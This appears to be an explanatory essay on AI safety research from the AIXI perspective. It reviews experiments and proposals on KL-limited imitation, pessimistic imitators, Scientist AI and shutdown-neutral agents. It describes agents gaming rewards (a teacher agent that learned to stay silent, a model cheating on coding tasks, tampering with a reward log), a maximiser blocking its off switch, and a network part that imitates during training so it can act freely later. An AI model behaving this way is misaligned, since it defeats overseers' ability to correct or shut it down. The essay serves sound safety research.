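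More training data hardly helps, because data recorded before an unprecedented event can't distinguish between two hypotheses that agree until it happens. New data only makes simple unprecedented events scarcer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They see a parallel in self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

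The experiment trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B played the student and served as the base policy. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens, and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student scored a neutral 0.5 and silence on both sides left room for many replies. For the 20-nat agent, the first few silences used many nats and later ones used very few, presumably because a language model gives an empty message high probability after several others. This agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent used almost its whole budget moving towards silence and only partly succeeded. GPT-3.5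 compared transcripts and judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 human conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was much further from people than from the model that imitates them. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't make silence less frequent, and with 20 nats they made it more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. A developer who watched only that average would have missed this.

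The experiment supports part of the theory by showing that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, and that most of the penalty for this comes at the start. The evidence is weaker for the part of the theory that matters in a catastrophe. Silence is simple, but its simplicity doesn't come from earning the most reward, and no agent waited for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour. Cohen and colleagues say that the systems they used were too weak to show the failure that the theorem describes. They also did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent hadn't learned to get much reward.

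*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports an independent experiment in which a small language model, Qwen3-4B, learned to solve programming problems in a setting where it could also cheat. Tightening the limit with a heavier KL penalty reduced the cheating, but the model's accuracy stayed within three points of its level before training, so it gained little of the usual benefit. This fits the claim that only a fairly tight limit would work, though an experiment on one small model can't rule out that an intermediate penalty would do better.

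Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of the leading hypotheses about the demonstrator. If the chance of pressing the button is 5%, 1% and 0 under three hypotheses, the imitator uses 0, and no budget, however large, allows that action. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the demonstrator is among the leading hypotheses, staying close to this imitator is at least as strict as staying close to the demonstrator. But nobody knows how to build one efficiently. A group of separately trained models might approximate the leading hypotheses, though Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic.

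### AIXI Labs' plan

AIXI Labs wants to do this kind of work systematically. According to *Announcing AIXI Labs*, its researchers will derive risks and remedies for idealised agents and then test them on agents built from language models. They hope to convince leading scientists of the danger with predictions that would otherwise seem surprising, and they may train misaligned models for this purpose. They also want to build prototypes of cautious agents that the big developers might adopt. They think these prototypes could plausibly succeed only if superintelligence takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment is easy. One idea is a version of the Monte Carlo agent in which a language model suggests possible actions and writes the programs that compute the reward.

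The plan is at an early stage. According to a job notice from AIXI Labs, its core team has three members (Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter and Aram Ebtekar), and the new employee would help build the lab's ability to run experiments essentially from scratch.

The founders expect conclusions that follow from a very general model, and that also pass experiments, to hold for future systems. This is reasonable if those systems will lie between language models and AIXI, since a result that holds for both is more likely to hold between them than one tested only on current models. If development takes another direction, agreement between the two is much weaker evidence. The results for the two also still differ greatly, since Cohen and Bengio's theorem allows for an agent that seizes control of its reward, while their experiment found only a rude teacher.

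### Doing without a maximiser

Other researchers would rather not build agents like AIXI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed getting the benefits of advanced AI from many separate services, such as one that designs circuits and another that checks the designs. Each service works on a bounded task and stops when it has finished, and people decide how to combine the results. The proposal assumes that services combined in this way can do nearly everything an agent could. If they are much slower than an agent, someone will automate the people's part too, and the result may be an agent.

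In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that systems that only imitate people are unlikely to pose an existential risk. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be a very poor imitation, which training discourages. They also answer six arguments for the opposite conclusion, most of which involve part of the system taking over the whole.

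Yudkowsky, for example, argued that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. The part of the system that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has only observed its choices affecting the computation around it. The simplest account of their effects covers only that computation, so the part has no reason to believe that it can affect the outside world.

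In Paul Christiano's argument about malign hypotheses, simulated beings broadcast data that match our observations. One reply is that the beings have to pick our world out of all the worlds they might want to influence. A hypothesis that picks out our world directly needs the same information and is shorter because it leaves out the beings.

Evan Hubinger and others suggested that a part of a network with its own goals might imitate people during training so that it could act freely later. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would only approve what another part had computed during training, so training could replace it with a constant "yes" and put its parameters to better use. They admit that this reply depends on the network's architecture.

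David Krueger's worry is harder to dismiss. He thought an imitator might learn to achieve a goal optimally, because this is simpler to describe than achieving it as a person would. Cohen and Hutter answer that the imitator has to fit all its data, and people never act optimally in that extreme sense. Yet according to the theorem about twins, an ideal imitator can't rule out simple, inhuman behaviour in new situations. Both claims can be true, since such behaviour would be extremely rare in an imitator that nobody optimised. But then the case for safety covers only that kind of imitator, and today's language-model agents are imitators that developers have trained further with rewards. The case also has little bearing on a million fast copies of an imitator working together, because no human data describes that.

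*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. It could help human scientists, or estimate whether an action proposed by another system would cause harm. The proposal assumes that a system can become very good at explanation without acquiring goals. It also depends on users not turning the system's answers into actions automatically. A program that repeatedly queried the Scientist AI for the action most likely to make money, and then took that action, would be an agent even if the Scientist AI alone was not.

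Elliott Thornley proposes still building agents, but training them to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Between a short run and a long one, such an agent would have a preferential gap, like the person choosing between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. He proves that, under some further conditions, the agent ignores how its actions change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time.

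Suppose an agent will run for either one day or two. If it leaves the off switch alone, both are equally likely, and it completes 5 units of work in a short run or 10 in a long one. Blocking the switch reduces the work by one unit in either case, but makes the long run 95% likely. An ordinary maximiser blocks the switch, because doing so raises its expected work from 7.5 units to 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.75. Thornley's agent compares only runs of the same length. It leaves the switch alone because it then completes more work in both short runs (5 units against 4) and long runs (10 against 9). This works only if training can produce such preferences and they last. If the agent starts comparing short runs with long ones as it becomes more capable, it will again have a reason to block the switch.

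Bostrom and Branwen replied to Drexler that the incentives to build agents are too strong, and the same objection applies to proposals to build imitators or a Scientist AI instead. Bengio and colleagues observe that the leading companies increasingly focus on systems that can plan and act across almost all human tasks. Demand for agents doesn't make the alternatives unsafe, but running a safe system doesn't by itself protect anyone from someone else's dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter therefore call for restrictions on long-term planning agents that would leave imitation learners mostly alone, so their programme also depends on governments adopting those restrictions. Without them, the alternatives might still be useful for research or for checking what other people's agents propose to do.

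### Starting from current models

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind assume that developers will keep using roughly the present methods for the foreseeable future. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't suddenly jump while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If this is right, researchers can find problems in weaker systems and fix them before the stakes get too high. Progress could still be fast, because if AI speeds up AI research, the inputs may grow so quickly that little calendar time separates one stage from the next.

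Even if capabilities improve without sudden jumps, a new kind of system could replace language models. Safety methods that rely on reading the reasoning models write in English would stop working if the new systems didn't reason in words. Assuming that future systems will resemble language models carries this risk, but it lets researchers develop methods that can be tested and used now.

Gradual growth in capability also doesn't guarantee gradual changes in behaviour. In the earlier example of an agent that could alter a log to get more reward, doing so was worthwhile with 397 tasks left but not with 396. Tests on agents with steadily longer horizons would have found no tampering until the horizon reached 397 tasks. Real agents would probably differ in how strongly they suspected that their reward followed the log, so some would try altering it at shorter horizons and give a warning, unless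 they also expected to be caught. A theory of ideal agents can help researchers identify which quantity to watch, even if no real system matches the theory.

### How much of an agent can people reach?

In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth compares research programmes by the access to an agent's internals that each takes for granted.

| Programme | Access it presumes | Wyeth's concern |
|---|---|---|
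| Causal incentives research, which draws diagrams of what an agent can influence | Formally none, but it is easy to assume that the diagram is also the agent's own picture of the world | People may overestimate their control over that picture and the agent's goals |
| Assistance games, in which an agent works out what a person wants | The model treats the person and the agent as basic objects | A real agent may only see a terminal, and it is unclear what the utility function of a terminal would be |
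| Singular learning theory, which studies how a network's structure develops | Fine detail of the network throughout training | Researchers don't know which generalisation to select for |
| Natural latents, which aims to expose the concepts a model uses | Very little at first, with the aim of gaining more | Progress will be difficult |
| AIXI | A goal, a planner, and a predictive model that people can't see into | Trained systems may not have a planner that people can find |

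Wyeth thinks AIXI has turned out to be a fairly accurate picture of pretrained networks, which are predictors whose inner workings nobody can fully interpret but whose output probabilities are visible. Reinforcement learning then turns the predictor into a policy without exposing any explicit planning. After that, the probabilities the model assigns to its own words describe what it will do and no longer just predict human text.

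The golden handcuffs design calls in a mentor when the agent's own estimate of its future reward falls to −1, but a language-model agent doesn't normally produce such an estimate. Engineers could train a second model to provide it. The design's guarantee would then depend on that model's accuracy in unfamiliar situations, where it is most likely to be wrong.

Wyeth thinks safety researchers should decide what access they would like future methods to provide, and have plans ready in case someone provides it. He considers a method that reads a clean statement of human values out of an alien mind unrealistic. Exposing a predictive model, training an agent on short-term feedback alone, or making it pessimistic about unfamiliar inputs all seem more achievable to him. He is sceptical of trying to give a superintelligence the right values directly, because theorems about AIXI hold for real systems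 only in the limit, if at all, and the remaining errors could spoil the result. He has more confidence in an agent that does limited damage while it keeps asking people to clarify what they want.
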